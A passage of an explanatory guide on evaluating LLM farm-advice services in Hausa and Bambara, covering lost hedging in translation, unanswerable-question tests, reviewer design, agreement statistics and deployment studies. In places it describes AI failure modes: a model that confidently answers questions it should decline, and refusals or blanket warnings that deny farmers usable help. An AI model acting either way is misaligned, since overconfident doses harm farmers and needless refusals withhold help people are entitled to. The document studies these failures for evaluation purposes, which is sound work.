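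None of the languages was low-resource, and Rathi and colleagues say the risks may differ in low-resource languages. The participants could also look up the answer, which many farmers can't do. These percentages are therefore not an estimate of how often Hausa speakers would trust a farm service.

They also observed that people tend to rely on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, even more than on strongly worded ones. An evaluator calculating the overconfidence rate should therefore count an instruction such as "Apply 60 kg of urea per hectare" as strongly worded.

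### Does "probably" survive the journey?

Even an exact translation of a phrase that expresses doubt may sound more or less doubtful to speakers of the other language. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give a range for how sure an AI seemed in 80 answers per language. Hindi and Italian speakers rated the most doubtful answers as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did. Japanese speakers rated the most confident answers lower than any other group did. Speakers of the same language varied too, and the average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi.

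Yet the Japanese speakers in Rathi and colleagues' study relied on every kind of wording more than they did in English. The two studies used different people and questions, but together they suggest that how sure an answer sounds doesn't determine whether someone will act on it, so a team testing its service with farmers should ask about both.

Doubt can also disappear before translation. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models can change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it, even while scores for similarity of meaning stay high. In medical texts, repeated rewriting could gradually remove the doubt. Farm advice may go through several rewrites, from a manual to a draft and then to a conversational reply, so a high similarity score does not prove that a "may" in the manual reached the farmer.

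A simple count can find such losses. The evaluator collects 100 English drafts that express doubt and 100 that don't. A native speaker listens to the final audio without seeing the drafts and marks each reply as certain, fairly sure or doubtful. The evaluator then counts how many of the doubtful drafts were marked certain and how many of the others were marked doubtful.

Software can find the English drafts with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes one list of words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and another of words that express certainty. Its method matches only whole words and ignores a match if any of the three words before it is "not" or a similar word. Farm advice needs further rules, because "may" can give permission ("you may spray again after 14 days") and "May" is also a planting month. A Hausa or Bambara list has to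 come from a native speaker, since a translation of the English one would miss other ways that speakers express doubt.

The reviewer should listen to the spoken advice because people also judge certainty by voice. *Beyond Text* (2024) treats pace, loudness and pitch as signs of a speaker's doubt. If a synthetic voice says "perhaps" as briskly as everything else, a listener may miss it. Nobody appears to have tested this with farmers who speak Hausa or Bambara.

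### Asking questions the service shouldn't answer

The team can also test for overconfidence by asking questions that have no good answer. For example, they can invent a pest, give it a plausible Hausa name and ask what to spray. A native speaker must first confirm that no district uses the name for a real pest. The service should reply with something like "I don't know that name. What does the insect look like?" A RAG system may instead retrieve advice on the most similar pest and present it as the answer. The evaluator should also check the English version of the question, because translation software may replace the invented name with a real one.

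A harder version combines real things in a way that is wrong, which *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) calls a false premise. For example, "How much fomesafen should I spray over my sesame?" names a real herbicide and a real crop, but wrongly assumes that one can be sprayed over the other. A service that replies with a dose repeats the mistake that ruined Wu's field.

Scoring needs a strict rule for what counts as declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, accepts a clear enough expression of doubt, but *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) doesn't accept a hedged best guess. The stricter rule suits pesticide questions because "probably 5 ml per litre" still gives the farmer a dose to spray.

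The team should also ask questions that lack necessary details, such as which pesticide to use without naming the crop. Reza and colleagues tested this in Bengali with 272 questions that called for a follow-up question and 51 that called for a refusal. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, responded as intended only 24% of the time. A model they had fine-tuned on farm advice did so once in 323 attempts. Its training examples always supplied an answer, which may have taught it always to answer, although the researchers didn't test that explanation.

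Every unanswerable question should have an answerable counterpart, such as the same question about a real pest. Otherwise a service that refuses every question would get a perfect score.

### The cost of caution

Suppose the service in the earlier example answers only the 60 questions where its confidence is 90%. It turns away 40 farmers, of whom 18 would have got a wrong answer and 22 a right one. Because the service's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the error rate among the answers it gives falls only from 38% to 33%.

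Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer harms a farmer as much as a right one helps, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the service should answer all 100 questions. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the answer has to be right more than 80% of the time, and neither group meets that standard. This assumes that a farmer who gets no answer neither gains nor loses, which understates the harm of refusing when pests are already eating the crop.

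Some refusals look safe but aren't in practice. In one of Reza and colleagues' examples, a farmer asks which pesticide to use on a rice pest. The approved reply tells the farmer to show a photo or description to the nearest extension officer before anyone recommends a product. In a district with one officer for thousands of farmers, the farmer may get no help at all. Asking what the pest looks like would be just as careful and more useful.

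Adding a warning to every reply is easier but does little good. If right and wrong answers all end with "consult an expert", the warning can't help a farmer tell them apart. Farmers may also miss it, as Wu did with the notice on his screen. A warning is more useful if it states the specific doubt, such as "This is the dose for rice. Do not use it on another crop."

### When to ask and when to refer

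Confidence scores in Hausa may be too weak for the service to use in deciding which questions go to a person, so it needs rules about things it can check. *KrishokTech* puts such rules in software outside the language model. Of 200 treatment questions from Bengali-speaking farmers, 30 named no crop. The software stopped all 30 and offered a choice of crops and some non-chemical advice. It let the other 170 through. It also has the farmer choose when a photo and a question are about different crops, removes doses that its sources don't support, and refers some requests to a call centre.

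The rules need to recognise local wording. A version that recognised only formal English and Bengali caught 1 of 85 high-risk requests with informal or indirect wording, while a version that first converted variants such as "parakwat" to "paraquat" caught all 85. The developers wrote these requests, so real requests may be harder to catch.

Asking a follow-up question makes sense when the farmer is likely to know the missing detail and it would change the advice. On a phone call, the service can't ask many questions before the farmer hangs up. Reza and colleagues rank six details by how well they separate possible diagnoses, with the crop first, the symptom second and chemicals already applied last. That order suits diagnosis but isn't always the safest. For a farmer in Heilongjiang who wants to know what to plant, the herbicide used last year may matter most.

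| Situation | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| The farmer hasn't named the crop | Ask for it before searching |
| The pest or product name is unknown | Say so and ask for a description |
| Several causes fit, and the first steps are harmless | Give those steps and explain how to tell the causes apart |
| No approved source supports a dose | Give no dose and refer the farmer to an adviser |
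| The farmer asks how to use a banned product | Refuse, explain why and refer |
| Someone may have swallowed or inhaled pesticide | Give the emergency number immediately |

When the system refers a farmer elsewhere, it should explain why and give a phone number that someone answers in Hausa. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that tells the user whether its documents lack the whole topic or only the detail needed, but its fallback message suggests consulting "a specialised source".

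Referring questions to human advisers takes staff. If a service gets 2,000 questions a week and refers 15% of them, and each adviser can return 100 calls a week, it needs three advisers. Before launch, a native speaker should call the referral number several times during working hours and record how long it takes to reach someone who can help.

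## Getting reliable results from a few native speakers

Almost every way of checking a Hausa or Bambara service depends at some point on a speaker of the language. Native-speaker reviewers grade the answers used to test an LLM judge, plant errors for software to find, and listen for a missing "not". Few people can do this well, and most of them have other jobs, so an evaluator may get only 40 hours of their time to assess a service that answers thousands of questions.

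### Choosing the reviewers

The best reviewer is an agronomist who speaks the farmers' language fluently. If nobody has both skills, the evaluator can pair a fluent speaker with an agronomist.

In a pair, the speaker listens to the answer and states its exact instructions to the farmer in English, and the agronomist then marks them. The speaker should not see the English draft and should pass on anything garbled, for example "It says to mix five caps, but not of what". Otherwise the speaker may tidy up the answer, as translation software does. A pair costs twice as much as a single reviewer. If each person spends six minutes on an answer, 40 paid hours cover 400 answers with one reviewer or 200 with a pair.

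Fluent speakers can misjudge an answer in an unfamiliar dialect, as the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out. A reviewer from Kano might mark a word as wrong that farmers around Sokoto use every day, or accept one that those farmers don't know. The evaluator should record where each reviewer grew up and try to hire from the districts the service will cover. In Borno, many callers would speak Hausa as a second language, so it would help to have one reviewer who does too.

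A native speaker's schooling also matters, because an agronomist will understand a Hausa sentence that borrows the English word "fungicide", but many farmers won't. After the main review, ten farmers can each listen to a few answers and explain in their own words what they would do. Ten farmers are too few to estimate an error rate, but if three of them describe using the wrong amount, the wording needs work.

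Reviewers of a voice service should listen before they see any text, because someone who has read the answer can miss a number that the synthetic voice mispronounces. They can play the answer once on an ordinary phone, write down the product, dose and timing, and then replay it to check. In Mali, listening also makes reviewers easier to find, since most Bambara speakers can't read the language.

### Independence and pay

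People who have spent a year building a service know what it is supposed to say, and may hear what they expect instead of what it actually says. In a smaller language, the available native speakers may already have worked for the developer, perhaps recording speech to train the software. The evaluator should hire reviewers directly, pay them the same whatever they find, and collect their marks before the developer sees them.

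For *BanTMedQA*, a medical project in Bangladesh, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors write answers to 2,000 patients' questions in Bangla, English or a mixture of the two. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing who had written it, and each saw the answers in a different random order. A farm evaluation can copy this by hiding which model or version produced each answer.

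The doctors earned more per hour, on average, than a newly hired government doctor. For agronomists, a government extension officer's hourly pay would be a comparable minimum. Paying by the hour is safer than paying per answer, which rewards reviewers for rushing. The budget should also cover training and the time reviewers spend discussing disputed answers.

### How Digital Green organises its reviews

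Digital Green used four experts to review the answers for Bihar. They had five to ten years' experience as extension officers, agronomists at non-profits or trainers of lead farmers, and all spoke both Hindi and English. Singh and colleagues describe the routine:

- New reviewers attend workshops and practise scoring answers.
- Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, drawn from across the crops and types of question.
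- Another 10% of each reviewer's queue consists of answers that already have a score, which shows whether the reviewer's standards are drifting.
- If two scores differ by more than one point out of five on any measure, a senior agronomist decides.

Reviewers agreed on over 90% of doses, application rates and other quantities. They agreed less often on questions such as whether to use organic or chemical treatment, where more than one answer can be right. In those cases, Digital Green records both options.

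The 90% figure is encouraging, but agreement doesn't prove that a dose is right. Two agronomists who learned from the same old manual will agree on an outdated dose, so reviewers should check quantities against current labels.

Digital Green tested whether agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model by having four experts each judge a different part of a set of 308 questions. No two experts judged the same question, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. If one expert strongly preferred longer answers, that preference determined the results for that expert's whole part of the test. Having a second expert judge 60 of the questions would have added about a fifth to the work and shown how often experts agreed.

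### Working with only one reviewer

An evaluator with only one reviewer can check how consistent that reviewer is by repeating some answers a week or two later without saying which. Mixing in answers with planted errors shows how many errors the reviewer catches. Someone else who speaks the language has to prepare the planted errors, but this takes a few hours and can be done from another country. Measuring agreement between people requires more than one reviewer.

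Neither check will find a mistake in the reviewer's knowledge. If the reviewer thinks a certain brand is an insecticide when it is a weedkiller, the repeated marks will still match. An agronomist should therefore check every answer that names a product, working from the reviewer's account of what the answer says. If there is money for a few hours of a second speaker's time, it is best spent on a random sample of the answers the first reviewer passed, because mistakes in those would reach farmers.

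### Why 96% agreement can be poor

Suppose two reviewers each listen to the same 200 answers, and each marks 6 as harmful. They agree on only 2 of those.

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: harmful | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 4 | 190 |

They gave the same mark to 192 answers, or 96%, but a reviewer who passed every answer without listening would have agreed with reviewer A on 194, or 97%.

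Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, defines it as:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would match if each kept the same totals but marked answers at random. Both would mark 0.03 × 0.03 of the answers "harmful" and 0.97 × 0.97 "safe", for a total of 94.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31.

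The same 96% agreement can give a very different kappa. If each reviewer had marked 100 answers as harmful, and 96 of those were the same, kappa would be 0.92. Kappa is also imprecise when harm is rare, because it then depends on a handful of answers. In the earlier example, the true value could plausibly be from about 0 to 0.66, so James's advice to report a confidence interval is important here.

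Many researchers switch to Gwet's AC1 when kappa is low. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when nearly all the marks are the same. In the example, it is 0.96. Ahmed and colleagues also switched to AC1 for their doctors, who agreed on 90.4% of the medical answers. Kappa was −0.011 and AC1 was 0.894, and the team called kappa uninformative because 95% of the ratings were favourable.

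Kappa was more informative than AC1 for a safety check. The doctors disagreed about 192 answers and both rejected only 4. If each had rejected 5% of the answers at random, they would both have rejected about 5. Two doctors could thus agree that most answers were good but hardly agree at all about which ones were bad. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 cannot simply be substituted for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance.

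The clearest solution is to publish the four counts along with the agreement on harmful answers alone:

Agreement on harm = 2 × answers both flagged ÷ (A's flags + B's flags)

This gives 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, for the farm reviewers and 8 ÷ 200, or 4%, for the doctors.

Low agreement on harm can mean that reviewers raise false alarms or that they miss harmful answers. In the farm example, suppose every flag is correct and the reviewers miss answers independently. Reviewer B caught 2 of the 6 harmful answers that A found. If B catches a third of all harmful answers, the 6 that B flagged are a third of about 18. The two reviewers together found 10, so about 8 would reach farmers. The estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to have a third person settle each disagreement.

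Ahmed and colleagues discarded the answers on which the doctors disagreed, which makes sense when building a set of trusted answers. An evaluator who does the same when checking a farm service will discard many of the harmful answers.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing harmful. The service may still give harmful answers, just too rarely for 300 to include one. The "rule of three" gives a limit:

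Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of answers checked

If native speakers find no harmful answers in a random sample of 300, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 1%. If 1% of answers were harmful, a sample of 300 would include none only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A service that gives 20 harmful answers among 2,000 each week would therefore have about a one in twenty chance of producing a sample with no harmful answers.

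The limit rises quickly if reviewers find anything.

| Harmful answers among 300 | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check 3,000 answers and find none harmful. At six minutes each, that would take 300 hours.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If farm reviewers catch only 70% of harmful answers, the limit for 300 answers rises from 1% to about 1.4%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for smaller groups within a sample. If 60 of the 300 answers are about pesticides, the limit for those 60 is 5%,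 which is not very reassuring.

All of this assumes that the answers come from a random sample of different questions. Reviewers learn little more from thirty versions of the same question about urea than from one, and answers that the developer chose can't support any limit.

### Sampling risky topics more heavily

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random sampling gives imprecise results when errors are rare. The usual remedy is to check more of the cases where errors are likely, then give those cases less weight in the total.

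Suppose a fifth of the questions to a service involve pesticides, herbicides or livestock medicines. A random sample of 300 would include about 60 of these chemical questions. The evaluator instead picks 120 chemical answers and 180 others, at random within each group. Reviewers find 6 harmful answers among the 120, or 5%, and 1 among the 180, or 0.6%. Adding them up gives 7 out of 300, or 2.3%, which is too high because the sample has twice the normal share of chemical questions. Weighting each group by its share of the real traffic gives:

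0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.6% ≈ 1.4%

If reviewers find no harm at all, checking the extra chemical answers lowers the limit for chemical answers from 5% to 2.5%, but raises the limit for the service as a whole from 1% to 1.3%, because reviewers have checked fewer of the other answers. This is usually worthwhile, since a pesticide error can do far more damage than most other mistakes.

Software will probably sort the questions into groups, and it can put some in the wrong one. If speech recognition turned a pesticide question into one about an insurance claim, the answer would end up in the low-risk group. Reviewers should listen to the farmer's question too, and note any in the wrong group. Those answers keep the weight of the group they were sampled from.

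### Correcting an automatic judge

An LLM judge can mark all 10,000 answers from a month's trial while reviewers mark 300 of them. The judge's total will be wrong unless the number of bad answers it passes happens to equal the number of good answers it fails, but the evaluator can use the reviewers' marks to correct the total.

Two figures describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

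True rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula used earlier to correct for translation errors, with different names for the two rates. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the answers, the true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.55, or about 5.5%. If the specificity is 0.93 instead, the true rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9%.

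Reviewers can't measure specificity that precisely in a few dozen hours. A random sample of 300 answers would include about 284 good ones, so the specificity estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The true specificity could be from 0.925 to 0.975, and the corrected rate from about 1% to almost 10%.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead takes the judge's overall rate of harmful answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that people have also marked. Suppose reviewers find 16 harmful answers among 300, while the judge flags 25 of the same 300. The judge's count is too high by 9 answers, or 3 percentage points. If the judge flags 8% of all answers, the corrected estimate is 5%.

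A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its marks predict the reviewers' marks poorly. It starts from the reviewers' rate, 16 ÷ 300 or 5.3%, and lowers it slightly because the judge flagged a larger share of the 300 (8.3%) than of all the answers (8%). With the best weight for this judge, about 0.37, the estimate is 5.3% − 0.37 × 0.3%, or 5.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the human-marked answers are a random sample. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give the following margins for the judge in the example, with 300 human marks, 10,000 answers and a true rate of 5.5%:

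| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | ±0.5 points, but centred on 8% |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.0 points |
| PPI | ±3.0 points |
| Reviewers' marks alone | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 points |

The uncorrected judge's estimate looks the most precise but is the most misleading. Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI both do worse than the reviewers' marks alone, and even PPI++ barely improves on them. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven current LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies, and found that human marks alone were more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate for all seven. On another test, AlpacaEval, a judge did give a more precise result.

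#### When a judge saves reviewers' time

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that, with PPI++, a judge reduces the number of human marks needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of its correlation with those marks. For the judge in the example, that fraction is about 0.21, so 300 human marks give about the same precision as 378 would without the judge, saving around eight hours. Raising the judge's sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.80 would increase the fraction to 0.35, while raising its specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase it to 0.44. Raising specificity helps more because most of a judge's errors are false alarms when harm is rare.

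Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises aiming for at least 0.4 and not using the judge below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human marks for each system tested. That is too few for rare harms, because if 5.5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 will include none of them about 19% of the time. Arawjo also advises using separate answers to adjust the judge's prompt. A judge tuned on the 300 marked answers will look better on them than on the rest.

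LLM judges' scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human scores. In one of Arawjo's examples, six LLM judges scored student essays on four topics. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with two human raters, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement. Yet the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics that was absent from the human scores for all the essays.

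Rogan-Gladen still has the advantage that it works even if harmful answers are much more common in the marked set than in real traffic, whereas PPI would be biased. An evaluator can therefore measure the judge's sensitivity on a set with many harmful answers. This assumes that the judge spots errors equally well in the marked set and in real traffic, which is doubtful if the errors in the marked set are planted.

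The judge's error rates also depend on which chatbot wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better, so a team comparing two Hausa chatbots needs human marks for both.

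### A plan for 40 hours

Suppose a Hausa voice service in northern Nigeria has answered 10,000 questions in a trial, a fifth of them about chemicals. The evaluator can hire two Hausa-speaking agronomists for 20 hours each. At six minutes per review, they can do 400 reviews in total.

| Type of review | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about chemicals | 120 | Harm where it is most likely |
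| Other answers | 180 | Harm in the rest of the service |
| Second reviews | 60 | Agreement between the two reviewers |
| Repeated answers | 20 | Whether each reviewer's standards drift |
| Answers with planted errors | 20 | The share of harmful answers they catch |

The first two rows make up the 300 answers in the sample, and the last two are the 40 controls. Each agronomist does 150 first reviews, 30 second reviews of answers the other reviewed first, and 20 controls, mixed together so that neither can tell which is which. Two-thirds of the second reviews should be of chemical answers.

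Before starting, the team agrees on the severity ranking and red lines, and writes down what decision each result would lead to. The agronomists then spend a paid half-day marking 20 practice answers and discussing their differences. The team can also time them during this session. If a review takes nine minutes, 40 hours will cover only about 200 answers, 40 second reviews and 26 controls.

For each answer, the reviewer listens to the farmer's question and then the reply, writes down the recommended action, and marks whether a farmer would understand the reply and whether following it could cause harm. A third agronomist decides on every answer that either reviewer flagged. At ten minutes each, 15 flagged answers would take two and a half hours, in addition to the 40 hours.

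| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| No confirmed harm in the 300 answers, and reviewers catch at least 18 of the 20 planted errors | Release the service and monitor it |
| Confirmed harm only in answers about chemicals, and reviewers catch at least 18 planted errors | Release it without chemical advice and refer those questions to an adviser |
| Confirmed harm in any other answer | Delay, fix the cause and review a new sample |
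| Reviewers miss more than 2 planted errors, or a second review finds harm that the first missed | Delay, retrain the reviewers and repeat the review |
| Farmers would not understand more than one answer in ten | Delay and improve the Hausa or the voice |

If the reviewers found no harmful answers, the evaluator can report that probably fewer than 1.3% of all answers and 2.5% of answers about chemicals are harmful. If the reviewers caught only 18 of the 20 planted errors, those limits rise to about 1.5% and 2.8%. At 2,000 questions a week, 1.5% would be 30 harmful answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and on what farmers would do without the service. It may be acceptable if the alternative is a shopkeeper who often recommends the wrong product.

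Restricting the service works only if the software can recognise questions about chemicals. If reviewers find that several of the 180 "other" questions were about pesticides, the restriction would let similar questions through, and the team should delay the release instead.

The rule for full release is strict. A service that gives 2 harmful answers in 1,000 would have only a 55% chance of giving none in 300 answers. Allowing one harmful answer would raise its chance of passing to 88%, but would also raise the chance for a service with 10 in 1,000 from 5% to 20%. Local agronomists and farmers' representatives should help choose between the two rules, because farmers lose out both when a safer service is held back and when a more harmful one is released.

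If the reviewers find no harm, an LLM judge can do little to tighten the limits, because nobody can measure how many harmful answers it catches. It can still help find harmful answers if the third agronomist listens to the 20 it rated worst among the other 9,700. Those 20 don't count towards the error rate because they aren't a random sample, but a confirmed overdose among them is enough reason to hold back chemical advice.

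The team also has to stick to the number of reviews it chose. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. A team that stops early because the first 200 answers look clean, or keeps adding answers until the rate falls, will make the service look safer than it is. After a fix, the new sample must use different questions, because the developer may have corrected the answers to the old ones individually.

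## What deployment studies show and how to monitor a live service

A review before launch covers one version of a service and the questions farmers asked during its trial. After launch, farmers with different accents start using the service and ask about new pests, and the developer replaces parts of the software. Several organisations have studied farm advisory systems in use. Most measured whether farmers liked the advice and acted on it, but few checked whether the advice was correct in the farmers' own language.

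### Surveys, logs and user tests

The AIEP programme in Kenya and Bihar aimed to reach people with little schooling and few digital skills, according to *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global, 2025). The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who used the programme's services, 38% of them women. Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of 60. Respondents rate how likely they are to recommend a service from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The firm's usual scores for digital farm services are lower, at 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

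A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. About 30% of the sample had a degree or other higher qualification, far more than smallholders in general, so the share who find it hard to understand is probably higher among the farmers the programme most wanted to reach. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the inputs.

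60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* covers 450 Kenyan users of Digital Green's chatbot, now spelled FarmerChat. Of these users, 99% called its recommendations trustworthy, and 87% had no good alternative. Interviewers reminded each farmer of the topics of their last three questions and asked what they had done. Two-thirds said they had acted on a reply, and 80% of those described an action that at least partly matched it. Together, these figures mean that about half the users (53%) at least partly followed the chatbot's advice, though some might have done the same without it.

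Farmers who follow good advice this readily may well follow a wrong dose too. If a service gives 20 harmful answers a week and farmers act on half of them, about 10 farmers a week are at risk.

The chatbot FarmerChat has grown quickly. In their 2024 paper on it, Singh and colleagues counted 15,000 farmers and 300,000 questions in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and reported that it had successfully answered over 75% of questions. An answer rate like this doesn't show how many answers were right unless agronomists have marked them. By the time Rural 21 published *Testing AI advisory services*, Digital Green put the number of users at over a million. Many users describe symptoms or send a photo, then ask about treatment, where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

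The same article describes user tests that Digital Green and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) are running in India and Kenya from 2025 to 2027. Researchers watch farmers use the app, hold group discussions and check whether the replies are accurate and affordable to follow. In the early findings, farmers trusted the advice more when it matched their experience and what other advisers had told them.

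In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International runs UlangiziAI, which answers questions in Chichewa or English over WhatsApp. *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers*, a post by NVIDIA, which makes the chatbot's processors, reports more than 4,000 questions in a three-month pilot. Few farmers there have smartphones, so the charity equips local agents to ask on their behalf. Each answer links to its source, which is more useful to an agent who can read the source than to a farmer who is listening.

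Crop2Cash, a Nigerian company, opened an AI phone hotline in July 2024. It launched in Hausa, Yoruba and English and has since added two languages, according to GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025). IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026), a November study involving Crop2Cash, found that farmers value digital advice for helping them sell more rather than grow more. A farmer who values a service for help with selling may rate it highly without ever trying its pesticide advice.

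| Evidence | Languages | What it measured | Correctness checked in the farmers' language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIEP survey | Mainly Swahili, Hindi and English | Satisfaction, understanding, use of advice | None reported |
| FarmerChat survey, Kenya | App offers 14 languages | Trust, recall, action | None reported |
| FarmerChat logs, 2024 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, English and three Indian languages | Users, questions, answer rate | Not part of these figures |
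| IFPRI user tests | Local languages in India and Kenya | Usability, trust, accuracy | Accuracy review included, but language not stated and results still to come |
| UlangiziAI pilot | Chichewa, English | Number of questions, user ratings | None reported |
| Crop2Cash study | Hotline offers Hausa, Yoruba, English and two others | What farmers value | No published check of the hotline's Hausa answers appears to exist |

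None of these studies evaluates a service in Bambara.

### What ratings and repeat use can show

FarmerChat lets users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most people will rate a reply before they have tried the advice, so the rating reflects whether it sounded clear and useful. Collecting ratings at harvest instead helps only a little, because a farmer whose maize recovers can't easily tell whether the treatment or the rain saved it, and nobody can see pesticide residue on a tomato.

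Harmful replies are also too rare to noticeably change the average rating. Suppose 90% of good replies get a thumbs-up, but only 50% of harmful ones do. If 1% of replies are harmful, the overall approval rate falls from 90% to 89.6%.

Repeat use has a similar weakness. Wu, the Chinese sesame farmer, kept using his AI app for about a year because its advice had worked. A farmer who loses a crop may stop using the service, and a survey of current users will then miss that loss. If trust rises when advice matches what farmers already believe, as the early IFPRI finding suggests, a chatbot that repeats a neighbour's outdated dose may earn more trust than one that corrects it.

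These measures do show whether farmers can use the service and find it worth their time, and without both, even perfect advice is useless. The measures can also help developers improve the answers. PxD's *Digital Precision Agricultural Extension (DPAE) platform Nigeria* describes a service that phones farmers with advice in Hausa. Farmers pick up about 72% of the calls and hear about 82% of the message when they do, so about 59% of the content reaches them. Farmers will often miss a safety instruction at the end of a message, so the developer should move it to the start.

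### Trials that compare farmers with and without advice

In a randomised trial, researchers offer a service to some farmers, chosen by lot, and compare their harvests and incomes with those of the rest. Researchers have begun several trials of generative AI farm advice but appear not to have published results from any of them. Two are registered, one in Kenya (Abate 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*) and one in Ethiopia (Abate and colleagues 2026, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*). Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo are running a third in northern Nigeria (2026, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*). J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya.

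| Place | Planned size | What it compares | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru County, Kenya | 600 villages, 3,000 observations | FarmerChat, a motivational video, both or neither | March 2027 |
| Oromia, Ethiopia | 317 villages, 2,600 farmers | No FarmerChat training; training for extension agents; training for agents who also sign up farmers | January 2028 |
| Northern Nigeria | 240 villages, 1,680 households | Four ways of giving chatbot advice on fertilizer | December 2027 |
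| Kenya, pilot | Not stated | A WhatsApp adviser and the usual services | January 2027 |

The Nigerian trial is directly relevant to overconfidence. Every household can use a chatbot in the local language. In one group, the chatbot gives a single figure for the expected return on fertilizer, while in the other three it explains how the return varies with the harvest and prices. Because every household has the chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than not.

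The three registered trials measure outcomes such as knowledge, farming practices and harvests. None lists the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, and a rare harm would hardly show in the averages. The Ethiopian team expects to detect a change in farm revenue of about 21% of the starting average. If bad advice destroyed the crops of one farmer in 100, average revenue would fall by about 1%. A trial could therefore find that a service helps farmers overall even if its advice ruins a few of them, so someone still has to check the answers.

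Researchers know more about other kinds of digital advice. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025) reports a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access to the service knew more, harvested slightly more rice and were much less likely to lose a crop. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* counts over 15 randomised trials in eight countries, but notes that some early services, such as text messages in India, had limited effects. Good advice by phone can clearly help, but many of the older services sent messages that people had written or approved, so their results don't cover the errors a chatbot can add.

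### Model, system and process

Kpodo and colleagues recommend evaluating advisory systems at three levels. A fertilizer question in Hausa shows how they differ.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Knowledge and reasoning | Does the LLM give the right amount of urea? |
| System | The service as farmers use it | Does a farmer calling from a noisy market hear and understand that amount? |
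| Process | Governance, risk and the role of experts | When the recommended amount changes, who updates the service and tells farmers who heard the old one? |

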